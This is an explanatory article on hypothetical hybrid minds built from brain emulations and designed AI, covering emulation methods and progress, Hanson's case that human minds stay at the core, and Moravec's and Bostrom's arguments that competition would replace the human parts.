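# Hybrid minds that combine emulated brains with designed AI

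## What emulated brains, designed AI and their hybrids are

A hybrid mind is made partly of an emulation and partly of designed AI. An emulation, which some writers call an "upload" or "em", is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its structure and inner workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Designed AI is an artificial mind that engineers build or train instead of copying it from a brain. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, so human hybrids are hypothetical. Most of the writing about them concerns the long run, including what would become of hybrids if engineers could build them and whether anything human would last in them.

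### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), gives the standard account of how to make an emulation. Technicians scan a brain, software turns the scan into a model, and a large computer runs the model. Present scanning methods destroy the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Algorithms line up the images and trace every neuron through the stack, and people correct the tracing errors. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

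To simulate a brain from the map, researchers also need an equation for each neuron that gives its output for any input. Each equation has parameters, such as how fast the cell recovers after firing and how strongly a given synapse pushes on the next cell. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 of them. Researchers find the values by recording living brains and adjusting the equations until the model neurons fire as the real ones did. Then they connect the model to a simulated body and surroundings, and start it.

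Builders of an emulation don't have to know how the brain thinks. They need the parts, the wiring and the local rules by which each part responds, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect intelligence to emerge from these in the model as it does in the tissue. They concede that some functional understanding is necessary, if only to tell which data matter. The approach depends on what they call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail between atoms and whole brain regions, a model can summarise the finer processes without changing what the brain does. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible. Because emulation doesn't require a full understanding of the brain, engineers building a hybrid could have a working emulation and still not know what a given part does, which they would want to know before replacing it.

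To make a designed AI, engineers pick an architecture and a goal (for a language model, predicting the next word) and let a training procedure adjust the parameters until the outputs score well. They don't copy the wiring from a brain. Schons compares designed AI to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame rather than feathers and muscles.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) builds this difference into its definition of emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which would write like the diarist and express her opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the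 diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

The companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets four requirements for a "minimal brain emulation": nearly all the neurons, wiring from an accurate synapse-level connectome, a diversity of cell types, and activity on the timescale of real neural firing. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and its faithfulness to the brain is measured separately.

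### One accountant, three hybrids

The kinds of hybrid differ in what happens to the emulation. Suppose a firm runs an emulation of an accountant who spent twenty years auditing construction companies.

Tool use is the loosest kind of hybrid. An emulated accountant uses designed software, and her emulation stays intact. For example, a language model reads four thousand invoices overnight and lists the unusual ones. She checks the list, recognises a trick she has seen before and calls the client. Without the software she would be slower, but still the same accountant. Biological accountants can work this way too.

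A plug-in module is a designed component wired into the emulation itself. It can add a function while leaving existing ones intact. For example, engineers might connect a ledger program to an emulated person's neurons so that she recalls a total the way she recalls seven times eight, instead of reading it off a screen. A module can also replace a function she already had. Engineers might disconnect the part of her emulated visual cortex that recognises printed figures and route the signal through a trained network that recognises them faster. She may notice no change, but if the module is later removed, she will be unable to read the figures on an invoice.

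In a partial rewrite, engineers replace some of the emulation's own code with an equivalent that takes less computation or works better, so there is no separate component to remove later. They might begin with the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in a tenth of the brain's volume. Replacing it with efficient code would eliminate four-fifths of the emulated neurons, and the emulated person would presumably still remember all her clients.

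These categories are not sharply separated. A module that takes over a function and a rewrite that does the same job differ mainly in whether the engineers keep a clean interface between the old and new parts. Some rewriting may happen before the emulation is finished. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a program emulating an old computer need not imitate every step of a mathematical routine, because the host machine's processor can do the calculation directly. They also allow that an emulation might use different levels of detail in different parts. Something roughly like a hybrid already exists for the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body whose developers gave it a vision model built from real fly wiring and otherwise fairly simple controllers.

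### Why "which side wins" is hard to answer

Emulations and designed AI are both software. An owner can copy either one, and the copies can work for hire at whatever price competition sets. People first asked a simpler question about emulations, which was whether they or designed AI would do most of the work if employers bought the cheapest mind that could do the job. If emulations did, the economy would remain under the control of minds descended from particular people.

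Hybrids make it hard to judge whether emulations or designed AI have won the competition for work. Suppose the accountant, with her ledger module, outsourced digit-reading and rewritten cerebellum, outperforms every purely designed auditor on the market. Emulations seem to have won. But suppose her owners then keep replacing parts, one or two a year, until all that remains of the scanned brain is its ability to spot suspicious invoices. Designed AI now does nearly all the work, even though she never lost a contract to it.

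There are four main positions on how hybrids will develop. Human minds might remain the core, with designed parts added around them. Competition might lead to the human parts being replaced until none are left. Hybrids might never get that far, because purely designed AI is cheaper and faster. Or a person might take in designed parts, even a great many, and remain the same person. The disagreement is partly factual, over whether a designed part can do a brain region's work and whether the remaining human parts stay useful enough to keep as AI improves. It is also partly about classification, since two people who agree on every fact about the accountant can still disagree about how much of her counts as human-derived.

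### What there is to inherit

Human inheritance is whatever passes from present human minds to future minds, and the phrase covers at least four things.

One is structure, the layout and dynamics of a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success for emulation include a "species generic" emulation, which has only this structure. It shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity but does not copy any particular person.

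Reproducing a person's memory and character requires a higher level of success. An "individual" emulation retains most of the scanned brain's memories and skills, and its activity resembles that brain's more than any other's. Sandberg and Bostrom also list emulations that could do the original person's job, have conscious experience, or be the same person, but they set these aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

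Values are what a mind cares about and acts on. Some researchers hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. Schons began working on the subject with that hope, but writes that he is now less certain of it, given how fast AI is advancing. In principle, a brain-like structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for good values. Engineers might train decent human values into a machine that isn't structured like a brain, and a faithful emulation of a cruel man would be cruel.

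The last is culture, such as language, law and double-entry bookkeeping. A language model trained on much of the internet has learned a great deal of it without copying anyone's neurons.

A claim about whether the human inheritance will survive means little until we know which sense of "inheritance" it refers to. The distinction would matter as soon as human emulations exist. Schons expects the first ones to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough of it. Such an emulation would inherit human brain structure but no one's memories. Emulations of particular people would come later, if at all.

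### Where emulation stands

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Mapping is the part of this work that has advanced furthest. Complete synapse-level connectomes exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, and the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The largest mapped piece of human brain is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. The map's makers had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when they released it.

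Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. Even in *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover around half.

In 2024 Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, and his colleagues modelled more than 127,400 fruit-fly neurons using the fly's real wiring. They tuned only one free parameter, and the model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. But its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, and Schons notes that the model did not fly, learn or sing. Zanichelli and colleagues do not think anyone yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Most models still leave out hormone-like signals between neurons, for example.

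A lack of data holds the field back more than a lack of computing power. A group at Fudan University has already run 86 billion model neurons, the number in a human brain, on some 14,000 graphics processors, though far slower than real time. The group had to extrapolate the wiring from a brain scan that cannot resolve single cells, so the model does not reproduce any particular person's brain. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, summarises a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick. According to the article, the limit on copying a living person's brain is how completely anyone can measure it. The reviewers expect models of individual people to combine detailed maps of small regions with statistical estimates for the rest. If the first personal emulations are built this way, some of their structure will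 be estimated rather than measured.

Better instruments may not close the gap, since Zanichelli and colleagues judge that recording single neurons across a whole human brain will never be possible. The remaining option is to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules, an approach Schons calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

### Which is likely to come first

Schons thinks a well-validated emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, could arrive in three to eight years with about $100 million in funding. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, published the same range in May 2026, but its article draws on Schons and another of the report's authors, so it adds little independent support. Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions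 of dollars, but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer, which extends the range to the end of the century.

Designed AI is already in use. Schons (2026) writes that language models can finish a sentence as a human would and increasingly reproduce other human behaviour, including voices. Designed AI also does some of the tedious work of brain emulation. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing system from Google Research, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

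Expert opinion leans the same way. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters in early 2025 what the first digital mind would be, meaning the first computer system with subjective experience. The median estimates were 50 percent for a machine-learning system, 15 percent for a brain simulation and 20 percent for there never being one. Respondents thought brain simulations were more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of experience at all (88 percent against 70), so the gap reflects what they expect engineers to build. The survey probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, and its questions were about experience, whereas competition for work depends on ability. Designed AI's lead in ability looks larger still, since a system can audit invoices whether or not it feels anything.

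Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought AI might speed up brain emulation. Schons doubts that the gains would multiply, because the pipeline has dozens of sequential steps and chemistry limits the speed of the slow ones, which involve handling tissue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats emulation as a separate route with its own bottlenecks, so progress or stagnation in deep learning need not affect emulation and designed AI equally. Emulation therefore has little chance of catching up with designed AI unless machine learning stalls for decades.

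Older writing often did not assume that designed AI would come before emulation. The economist Robin Hanson worked out a scenario in which emulations arrive first. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a well-defined goal that could be reached by extending known technology, while AI had no clear measure of how far off success was. They did list AI overtaking emulation among the risks to their forecast. Designed AI is now more likely to come first, perhaps by decades. Engineers would then be adding emulations to established AI systems, rather than fitting AI modules to an established workforce of emulations as the older scenarios suggest. An emulation would need to offer something the existing AI lacked.

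## The case that human minds remain the core of hybrids

Robin Hanson thinks human minds could stay at the centre of hybrids for a long time, even in a competitive economy where nobody protects them. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that if emulations take over most work before designed AI can, engineers will keep building other systems around human-like minds. In another post, *A Tangled Task Future*, he argues that human minds combine many different abilities unusually well, which matters most in the jobs that are hardest to automate.

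### Building around the minds in use

Hanson begins with the example of an older software engineer at Microsoft in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016 as much as she can. She should hope that Microsoft keeps dominating operating systems, because her code fits Microsoft's frameworks, the shared foundations that other programmers build on. If frameworks from Apple or Google win, engineers will redesign more systems from scratch and replace her choices with their own. A young engineer with the same ambition should hope that the new frameworks win, since she can move to them early and shape them.

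Hanson treats human minds and ordinary software as two frameworks of this kind, and he considers human minds much stronger at present. But software improves faster and sometimes takes over human jobs, while the reverse almost never happens.

Suppose software keeps improving until it does nearly all jobs. Along the way, engineers would copy the little they understood of the brain. By the time neuroscientists understood much more, engineers might have invested so heavily in other designs that borrowing from brains was no longer worth the effort.

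If emulations become feasible well before that point, they replace human workers almost at once. Because an emulation costs less than a human, firms with the same quality of software give more of their work to minds, and less to software, than they would if they could hire only humans. Communication, trade, war and politics then develop around human-like minds for longer. For example, an emulated accountant needs reports she can read and contracts she can understand, so her employers would keep paying for both.

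Emulations would also look for useful ways to take brain emulations apart and modify them, and Hanson expects them to get further with this than humans would have alone. They would use what they learned both in ordinary software and in hybrids of ordinary software and emulations. These programs would inherit mostly structure from human minds. For example, a search program modelled on the way the accountant's memory retrieves a face would contain none of her memories.

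Hanson uses "longer" to mean more doublings of the world economy and more technological change, rather than more years. In the *Introduction* to his book *The Age of Em*, he guesses that the era of emulations might last only a year or two, with the economy doubling every month or so. That makes roughly 12 to 24 doublings, which would take 240 to 480 years at the pace he gives for the last century, one every twenty years. So even if the human legacy ended with that era, it would have lasted through centuries' worth of economic change.

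Hanson concludes that a typical person who wants people like herself to persist should prefer emulations to come first. She could instead save money for the distant future or try to strengthen global governance, but he thinks neither has had much long-run influence. Living things and cultures have mostly shaped the far future by filling the near future with more of their own kind.

### What horses left behind

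A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked what lasting influence horses had on transport that would have been missing if people had gone straight from walking to cars. The question is awkward for Hanson because horses pulled the world's carts for a very long time, yet had no influence on the car's engine. Hanson apparently replied that horses' needs were so close to human needs that people had not changed much to accommodate them.

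On this view, an intermediate technology leaves a large legacy only if people had to reshape a lot around it. Human minds should then leave a much larger legacy than horses did, since people have designed nearly every office, form and law to suit them. But much of that legacy might be the institutions built around human minds rather than the minds themselves. Lorries can use roads built for carts, and designed AI might work well under contract law. The view gives a good reason to expect human institutions to last, but a weaker reason to expect human minds to keep running them.

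Hanson has used horses to make the opposite point, warning in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that machines could become better than humans at almost all jobs, as cars are better than horses at almost all transport. When machines are very unlike humans, he said, each can be better at many jobs. But emulations are such close substitutes for humans that if they were much better at any job, they would probably be better at nearly all of them. By the same reasoning, emulations can remain better than designed AI at many jobs only while the two stay different, and a language model is a much closer substitute for an accountant than a spreadsheet was.

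Another comment raised the possibility of "brain-rooted external cognitive extensions", which would be hybrids of a sort. Neither of Hanson's two scenarios starts with them, but he told a reader that he expects emulations to use lots of normal software, and more of it over time, as humans have.

### Tangled tasks

If emulations and software work side by side, someone has to decide which gets each job. Hanson compares automation to untangling a heap of cables. Most people would start with the least tangled cable in the least tangled part of the heap, and he thinks they automate work in the same order.

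In his terms, two tasks are connected when people must coordinate them carefully and in detail. A task is tangled when it sits in a dense region of the network these connections form, even if it has few direct links. The network includes the world outside work, so someone working alone can have a tangled task if it depends on many details of her surroundings. For the accountant, copying a total from an invoice is barely tangled. Deciding whether to approve a builder's accounts is very tangled, because the answer affects the client, the bank, the tax office and her colleagues, and any of them may question it later.

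Hanson says that planning, selling, advising, resolving conflicts and judging quality are on average more tangled than monitoring, estimating, operating machines and repairing equipment. He adds that people who do tangled work tend to earn more, and that the most tangled work tends to happen near the centres of the largest cities.

Cost explains the order in which tasks are automated. To automate a task, a firm pays to write the software and adapt neighbouring tasks to it, and then pays for hardware whenever the program runs. The tasks people do most often repay the initial expense soonest. A task closely connected to others needs more elaborate software and more changes to neighbouring tasks. Before computers, humans had to do even simple sums, which used a tiny fraction of their ability, and programmers automated those first. As hardware became cheaper, firms could spend more on software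 and automate harder tasks.

Until now, humans have competed with software at a disadvantage because their minds are stuck in their brains. Brain hardware is good at memory and parallel computation, but it communicates very poorly with outside systems and doesn't improve. An emulation can run on the same artificial hardware as the software it competes with. Hanson writes that competition for each task will then depend on whether a descendant of the human mind does it better than a descendant of today's software or software that people make in some other way.

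### Two advantages of an old design

Many people expect the human mind to lose that comparison every time. Evolution shaped it for foraging, on limited hardware, and Hanson notes that it came with no documentation or test suite. He replies that the world is full of legacy systems, old systems that people keep because much else depends on them and replacing them would cost too much, and he suggests that human minds could be one. He doesn't claim to know what software will win in the very long run, but he argues that the descendants of human minds have two large advantages.

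One argument for keeping human minds at the core of hybrids is that people have already designed a great many tools and standards for them. Anyone who replaced human minds would have to change those tools and standards too, or build a replacement that works with them.

The second option is a serious problem for Hanson's argument. Other systems have adapted to the outward behavior of human minds, such as reading English, signing contracts and clicking buttons. A bank that corresponds with the accountant doesn't depend on how her memory works. Any mind that writes acceptable letters can take her place, and language models already write in human languages and use software made for people. The fact that other systems have adapted to human minds therefore protects human language and law better than it protects the human brain.

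The other advantage is how well the brain's parts work together. A brain has limited volume, so evolution could fit only a limited number of mental tools into it, but it had a very long time to find better ways to connect them. Hanson thinks the result is far better integrated than almost any software. Programmers have built substitutes for many separate human abilities, with varying success, but in his view they have little idea how to combine them as smoothly. Integration matters much more for deciding whether to approve a client's accounts than for copying invoices, because the decision draws on arithmetic, memory, law and a sense of when the client is lying.

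Good integration also helps a system survive change. Hanson observes that software becomes more tangled as people adapt it to new circumstances, until it is so fragile that they are tempted to start again. He thinks that until engineers learn to integrate software well, they may have to keep throwing large systems away and relying on human-like minds to design the next ones.

Brains have a similar problem. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects an emulation to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries. But an employer could retire that emulation and train a younger copy, so the basic design would stay in use.

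### The hybrid Hanson expects

Hanson suggests that systems descended from human brains may keep two old networks at their core, even as new mental modules connect to them. He identifies these networks as the most tangled regions of the brain. One manages attention, working memory and decision-making, and the other manages mind-wandering, the retrieval of long-term memories and self-reflection. Engineers would probably leave them until last, because so many other parts of the brain have to work with them.

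In the accountant's case, a ledger module might supply figures to her working memory network, while her original memory network still recalls the contractor who padded his invoices nine years ago. She and her colleagues might use recognisable descendants of natural language and contract law to talk and make agreements, though the language would carry far more information.

In the book, Hanson is more cautious about modified minds. He assumes that people still understand brains poorly when emulations arrive, so nobody can usefully reorganise a brain beyond a limited set of tweaks. Emulations may enlarge or shrink particular brain regions. They are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, though they might have less inclination towards art, sex or parenting. He expects the most entrenched features of the mind to last longest, including those that support social life and those that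 humans share with most mammals.

The book's chapter *Variations*, on change within the era, also gives little sign of deep hybrids. After an early burst of exploration, the range of feasible tweaks grows slowly and perhaps adds little value. But emulations use more software tools as parallel software, which divides work among many processors, becomes more efficient relative to emulation. So the hybrids Hanson worked out in most detail are largely cases of tool use. The human core with modules attached would presumably come later, and he told MIT IDE that he doesn't know what follows the era of emulations.

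The human core of hybrids would come from few people. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work, and he describes them as able, focused workaholics. A critique at Econlib (2016) went further and argued that emulations would differ only modestly from other AI, because employers would choose the most robot-like humans to copy. That is probably too strong if Hanson is right that emulations have friends, lovers and hobbies. But the critique does show that a future economy could run entirely on human brain structure and still lose much of the range of human character, including people who dislike long hours.

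### If designed AI comes first

The argument about legacy depends on emulations arriving before software displaces most workers. The blog Bayesian Investor called slow progress in other kinds of AI one of the most important assumptions in Hanson's book. Hanson expected other AI to be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrive. That now looks doubtful. Even if human emulation arrives on Schons's optimistic date, the argument requires people to hold most jobs until the late 2040s.

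Hanson now speaks more cautiously about whether emulations will come first. In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview about ten years after the book, he said emulations are "not obviously" the first kind of AI that people will get. He still gave them "a substantial chance" of being the first at human level. He gave no figure, except to say that a future with a 1 percent chance deserves a book and that this one has at least that chance. He also said he now fears, and maybe even expects, that the future he described will arrive later than he had hoped.

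In an earlier conversation on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed the prospect of full human-level AI in 60 to 90 years and of a pause in innovation lasting several centuries. Slow progress in designed AI would give emulations time to catch up, but a general pause would delay emulations too.

Hanson's argument depends on when software takes people's jobs, which may be long after it can do the main task in them. A discussion published by the political scientist Yascha Mounk gives some support for such a lag. The speaker says most economists think in terms of weak links, where a step that nobody can speed up, such as a clinical trial, limits the whole process. Translation seems to be a solved problem, yet world labour statistics show no drop in translation work. This fits Hanson's view that tasks are hard to separate from the jobs around them. It also fits the simpler explanation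 that employers are slow to change, in which case the lag might not last until the 2040s.

If designed AI does take most jobs first, Hanson's reasoning about legacy works against emulations. Firms would already have built their systems around designed AI, and an emulated accountant who arrived in 2060 would be like an engineer who specialized in a framework that most firms had rejected. She might find work as an add-on to an existing system, but she would be unlikely to become its core.

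Language models would still pass on human culture, and more of it than Hanson allowed for. He assumed in his post that designed AI could take from human brains only what engineers understood, but language models learn ways of reasoning that nobody had to explain first.

Hanson seems less worried about designed AI coming first than his post suggests. In the interview he predicted that language, law and trade would last indefinitely, and said it isn't very important to him that the future share all his cultural values. Info-Tech Research Group summarises him as saying that people should think of AI as their descendants. Someone who accepts that view has less reason to care whether emulations come first.

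### Whether designed software is still badly integrated

The case from tangled tasks depends on designed software remaining badly integrated, but not on emulations arriving first. Hanson bases the premise about software on how organisations write programs. Their programs are less well integrated than those written by one person, and the structure of the programs tends to mirror how the organisation communicates. He suspects that software written by such software would be even less well integrated.

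This describes a payroll system fairly well but a large language model poorly. Engineers train one network on many kinds of material, and training adjusts its connections together, so nobody has to decide how translation should link to arithmetic. Hanson attributes the brain's integration to evolution's long search for good connections. Training is also such a search, and it can succeed without anyone understanding the result.

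In a research proposal to the foundation Open Philanthropy, Hanson listed three possible sources of the first human-level AI: brain emulations, a fairly steady accumulation of software tools, and a more dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds. His claim about poor integration is strongest for AI built from accumulated tools. General AI agents look more like the product of an architectural breakthrough, at least in this respect.

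The agents of 2025 and 2026 use such a model to carry out tasks with many steps. An agent given the accountant's four thousand invoices can plan the check, write a program to run it, look up a supplier and draft a letter to the client. The same network does all of this, including planning and communicating, which Hanson lists among the more tangled tasks. This makes his claim that people have little idea how to assemble a well-integrated whole much harder to defend.

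Hanson could reply that doing each step well is not enough. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that even an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated environments. An agent might pass a test on every step of an audit and still fail at the whole audit, because a fact from the second week changes what it should have done in the first. Developers also surround the model with ordinary software that stores its notes and controls what it may do, and this software can have all the faults Hanson describes.

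Benchmark scores alone can't settle the matter. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, the leader of a Princeton team that studies how to evaluate agents warns that the public tends to misread rising scores as a sign that agents will soon take all jobs, though he allows that this may happen. A direct test of Hanson's claim would keep the steps equally difficult while increasing the number of other tasks each one affects. If agents fell behind people as that number grew, Hanson would have a case for keeping the human core. Otherwise, the case would rest on the cost of replacing what is already installed.

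Even an economy of emulations might erode this advantage. Hanson expects very fast emulations, alone or in small teams, to spend whole subjective lifetimes building a single software system. He also says that software from a single author is better integrated than software from an organisation. The emulations would then be writing software that could do their own tangled work. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Sandberg notes that the era of emulations may soon give way to something far more radical, a worry that the blogger Scott Alexander had already raised with Hanson.

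## The case that competition replaces the human parts one by one

Hanson expects the most tangled parts of an emulated mind to outlast the rest. Other writers think those parts would be replaced too, in an economy where each replacement pays for itself. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) describes how this could happen to an uploaded human who has to earn a living among AIs.

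### From the body inwards

Moravec imagines a distant future in which a computer network fills most of the inhabited universe. Programs at least as clever as people live there alongside uploaded humans, and everyone trades work for memory and computing time. Those who earn too little shrink, disappear or merge with others, as companies do now.

An uploaded human starts at a disadvantage because she needs storage for a body as well as her mind. Moravec writes that people begin to hallucinate after twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank, and he thinks an upload would need a simulated body to stay sane. He estimates that a human brain would fit into less than 10¹⁵ bits. If her body and surroundings take a thousand times as much, the total is about 10¹⁸ bits, so roughly 99.9 percent of her storage holds something other than her mind. An equally intelligent AI could do without that body and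 those surroundings. Moravec's example is a chess program, which works on a compact mathematical description of the game and doesn't simulate wooden pieces or an opponent's stare.

An emulated person also needs software to translate everything in the network into something she recognises, so other programs appear as animals or demons, data as books, and accounting entries as gold coins. This translation uses computation, and her emulated brain uses more to turn the scenes back into abstractions. An emulated accountant who needed only a total would still use computation to render and interpret the coins.

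She first saves computation by dropping her simulated body and the parts of her brain that interpret raw sensation. Simpler programs replace them and produce roughly the same effect in her consciousness. Her world still has colours, smells and faces, but the software computes only the details she notices.

That leaves her behind the AIs, whose thinking fits their tasks. So she is tempted to buy programs from them to replace her innermost mental processes, a few at a time, until her thinking has no trace of a body. Moravec calls the resulting mind "wonderful" in its clarity and breadth, but says nobody could still consider it human.

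Earlier in the essay he describes doctors replacing failing brain tissue with electronic equivalents until no tissue remains, and he holds that the patient's thoughts and awareness continue. So in his view, replacement ends a human mind only when the new parts think differently from the old ones.

A few uploads might keep their human structure and sell "human-flavored art". Moravec also expects that later, when no working mind has a human structure, superminds will occasionally recall the human past in such detail that the people in it will live again as simulations.

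The translation cost looks less certain now than it did in 1992. Since language models write in human languages, an emulated accountant could read their messages to each other without having the programs presented to her as demons. She would need that kind of translation only if AIs moved to formats that people can't follow. Moravec also assumes that a program bought from an AI would work inside a human mind, and making that happen is the harder engineering problem.

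### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gives that problem more attention. His target is the belief that evolution, left alone, tends to lead somewhere good. He tells a story he calls "the mindless outsourcers" to show how it could lead somewhere terrible, though he doesn't claim that it will. It has four premises:

1. Researchers learn to isolate single modules of an uploaded mind and connect them to modules from other minds, perhaps after some training.
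2. Modules that follow a common standard cooperate better and so produce more, which creates pressure to standardise. If several standards survive, some modules may specialise in translating between them.
3. Uploads buy in more and more of their own functions. They outsource arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives, which they leave to an "executive" module that scans their goals and manages their assets.
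4. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them.

If all four hold, human-type minds may have no place left. The survivors might be single modules, vast colonies of modules, or minds about as complex as ours but with a completely different architecture.

Outsourcing a task can lead an emulated mind to delete the part of itself that did the task, because it pays for the computation each part uses. Once an emulated accountant rents arithmetic from outside, her own arithmetic circuits are an expense with no return, and she has a reason to delete them. A biological accountant who leaves arithmetic to a spreadsheet saves nothing by neglecting the part of her brain that adds up, since she has to feed it anyway.

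The modules in Bostrom's first premise come from other uploads. The accountant might use a mathematician's arithmetic and a barrister's command of language. Every part of her would then derive from a human brain, but she would no longer be a copy of any one person. Engineers add designed parts as they build architectures that biological neurons can't support.

The fourth premise doesn't require anyone to alter her own mind. The accountant can refuse every module and keep her emulation exactly as it was when scanned. Her clients then go to a competitor who accepted the modules, and employers make a million copies of that competitor. The human parts can therefore vanish from the working population even if no individual ever gives one up, which makes this version harder to resist than Moravec's.

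If the accountant outsources her decisions to an executive module that pursues her goals faithfully, her values survive even though the module contains none of her brain. But competition acts on goals too. Uploads who want only to expand will spend their income on more copies of themselves, and they will soon far outnumber those who spend part of theirs on long holidays.

### If the modules have to fit each other

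Bostrom concedes that the second premise may fail. A mathematics module might work well only with a particular kind of language module, and both might need to fit the executive module. Standardising the modules could then be almost unworkable, and the most efficient arrangement might be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind. Hanson makes a similar point, but he starts from the brain's integration rather than from separate modules.

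But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of it. A human bundle of abilities may be the best arrangement only for neurons confined to a skull. Once engineers can copy modules at will and send signals between brains at high bandwidth, a different arrangement may be best.

Even if the concession is correct, it only gives a reason to expect minds of roughly human form, with arithmetic, language and decision-making parts that fit together. Engineers could design all of those parts from scratch to fit together better than the evolved ones do. The human parts are safe from replacement only if new parts can't be made to fit the old ones and nobody can build a better complete set.

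Bostrom cites economists' work on the size of firms in a footnote, as background for judging the scenario, but he doesn't pursue it. In 1937 Ronald Coase asked the classic question in that field, why firms do anything in-house when they could buy it. He answered that buying has its own costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing a contract. Firms therefore tend to outsource cleaning and payroll, and to keep work in-house when they can't easily specify it in advance.

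If minds are similar to firms, an accountant would outsource arithmetic early, because anyone can write down what a correct sum is. She would wait much longer to outsource her sense of when a client is lying, or never do it. The economics of the firm doesn't support Bostrom's picture of outsourcing that proceeds smoothly from arithmetic to running one's life, though we can't tell from it where outsourcing would stop. Better technology also tends to lower the cost of buying from outside, and a module that could inspect another module's code would need fewer of the checks that make contracts expensive.

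### A society with nobody in it

Bostrom fears that the machines that replace biological humans might not be conscious. He doesn't object to minds that run on silicon, and he doesn't think the replacement alone would be a loss.

He reaches this conclusion by considering things that people already treat as having no welfare of their own. A multinational company is a complex system made of people, but people generally assume that it feels nothing beyond what they feel, and they close it down without guilt when it serves nobody. Similarly, a neurosurgeon who removes a damaged module from a brain doesn't wrong the module. If competition leaves only single modules and huge assemblies of them, every surviving entity might belong to one of these two classes, and an economy richer and cleverer than any before it could have no one in it to benefit.

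His 2004 paper also describes a second scenario, in which the workers stay conscious but experience nothing worthwhile. Humour, friendship, sport and art helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but he sees no guarantee that they will remain an advantage. The fittest way of life might be endless drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom returned to both worries in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he set them in a labour market of copied minds. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of part of the book's chapter 11, gives the main points. Employers might copy an emulation for one job and switch the copy off afterwards. Minds that outsource many parts of their thinking would become less distinct as individuals. In the long run they might not be conscious, if consciousness isn't the most effective way to earn a wage.

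The book also gave the fear its best-known image, "a Disneyland with no children". Raemon (2022) uses the phrase in *Takeoff & Takeover* to introduce a collection of posts on AI. In a post reproduced by Slate Star Codex Abridged, Scott Alexander notes that Bostrom hedges a lot, but thinks Bostrom is worried that consciousness itself, and not just love or art, may be unproductive.

The claim that competition would eliminate consciousness depends on a further premise, that a mind can do the work equally well without being conscious. If any system that plans, remembers and pays attention well enough is conscious, competition can't remove consciousness. The comparison with companies doesn't settle the question. A company is presumably not conscious even though its members are, but a brain is conscious even though it is made of neurons that presumably are not. A colony of modules might be like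 either, and nobody has a test to determine which. This doesn't defeat Bostrom's argument, because he only wants to show that the optimists' confidence is unjustified. It does mean that the loss of human structure is much better supported than the loss of consciousness.

He doubts that play and conscious experience would survive as displays, in the way that a peacock keeps a burdensome tail because it proves he is healthy. Many such displays serve to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. Employers could also hire auditors to inspect a mind directly, which would be cheaper than judging it by displays such as humor. Some displays, such as gang violence, aren't worth preserving.

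### Dulling the human parts instead of replacing them

Alexander reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in his 2016 Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to help humanity, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother will use the car to drive her child to football practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a better algorithm. Eventually its only customers are other automated companies. Each change is profitable, but by the end the business no longer serves anyone's purposes. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land.

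He places Hanson's emulations partway to it. They no longer have biological bodies or have children in the ordinary way, and he expects employers to go further by adjusting the emulations' minds.

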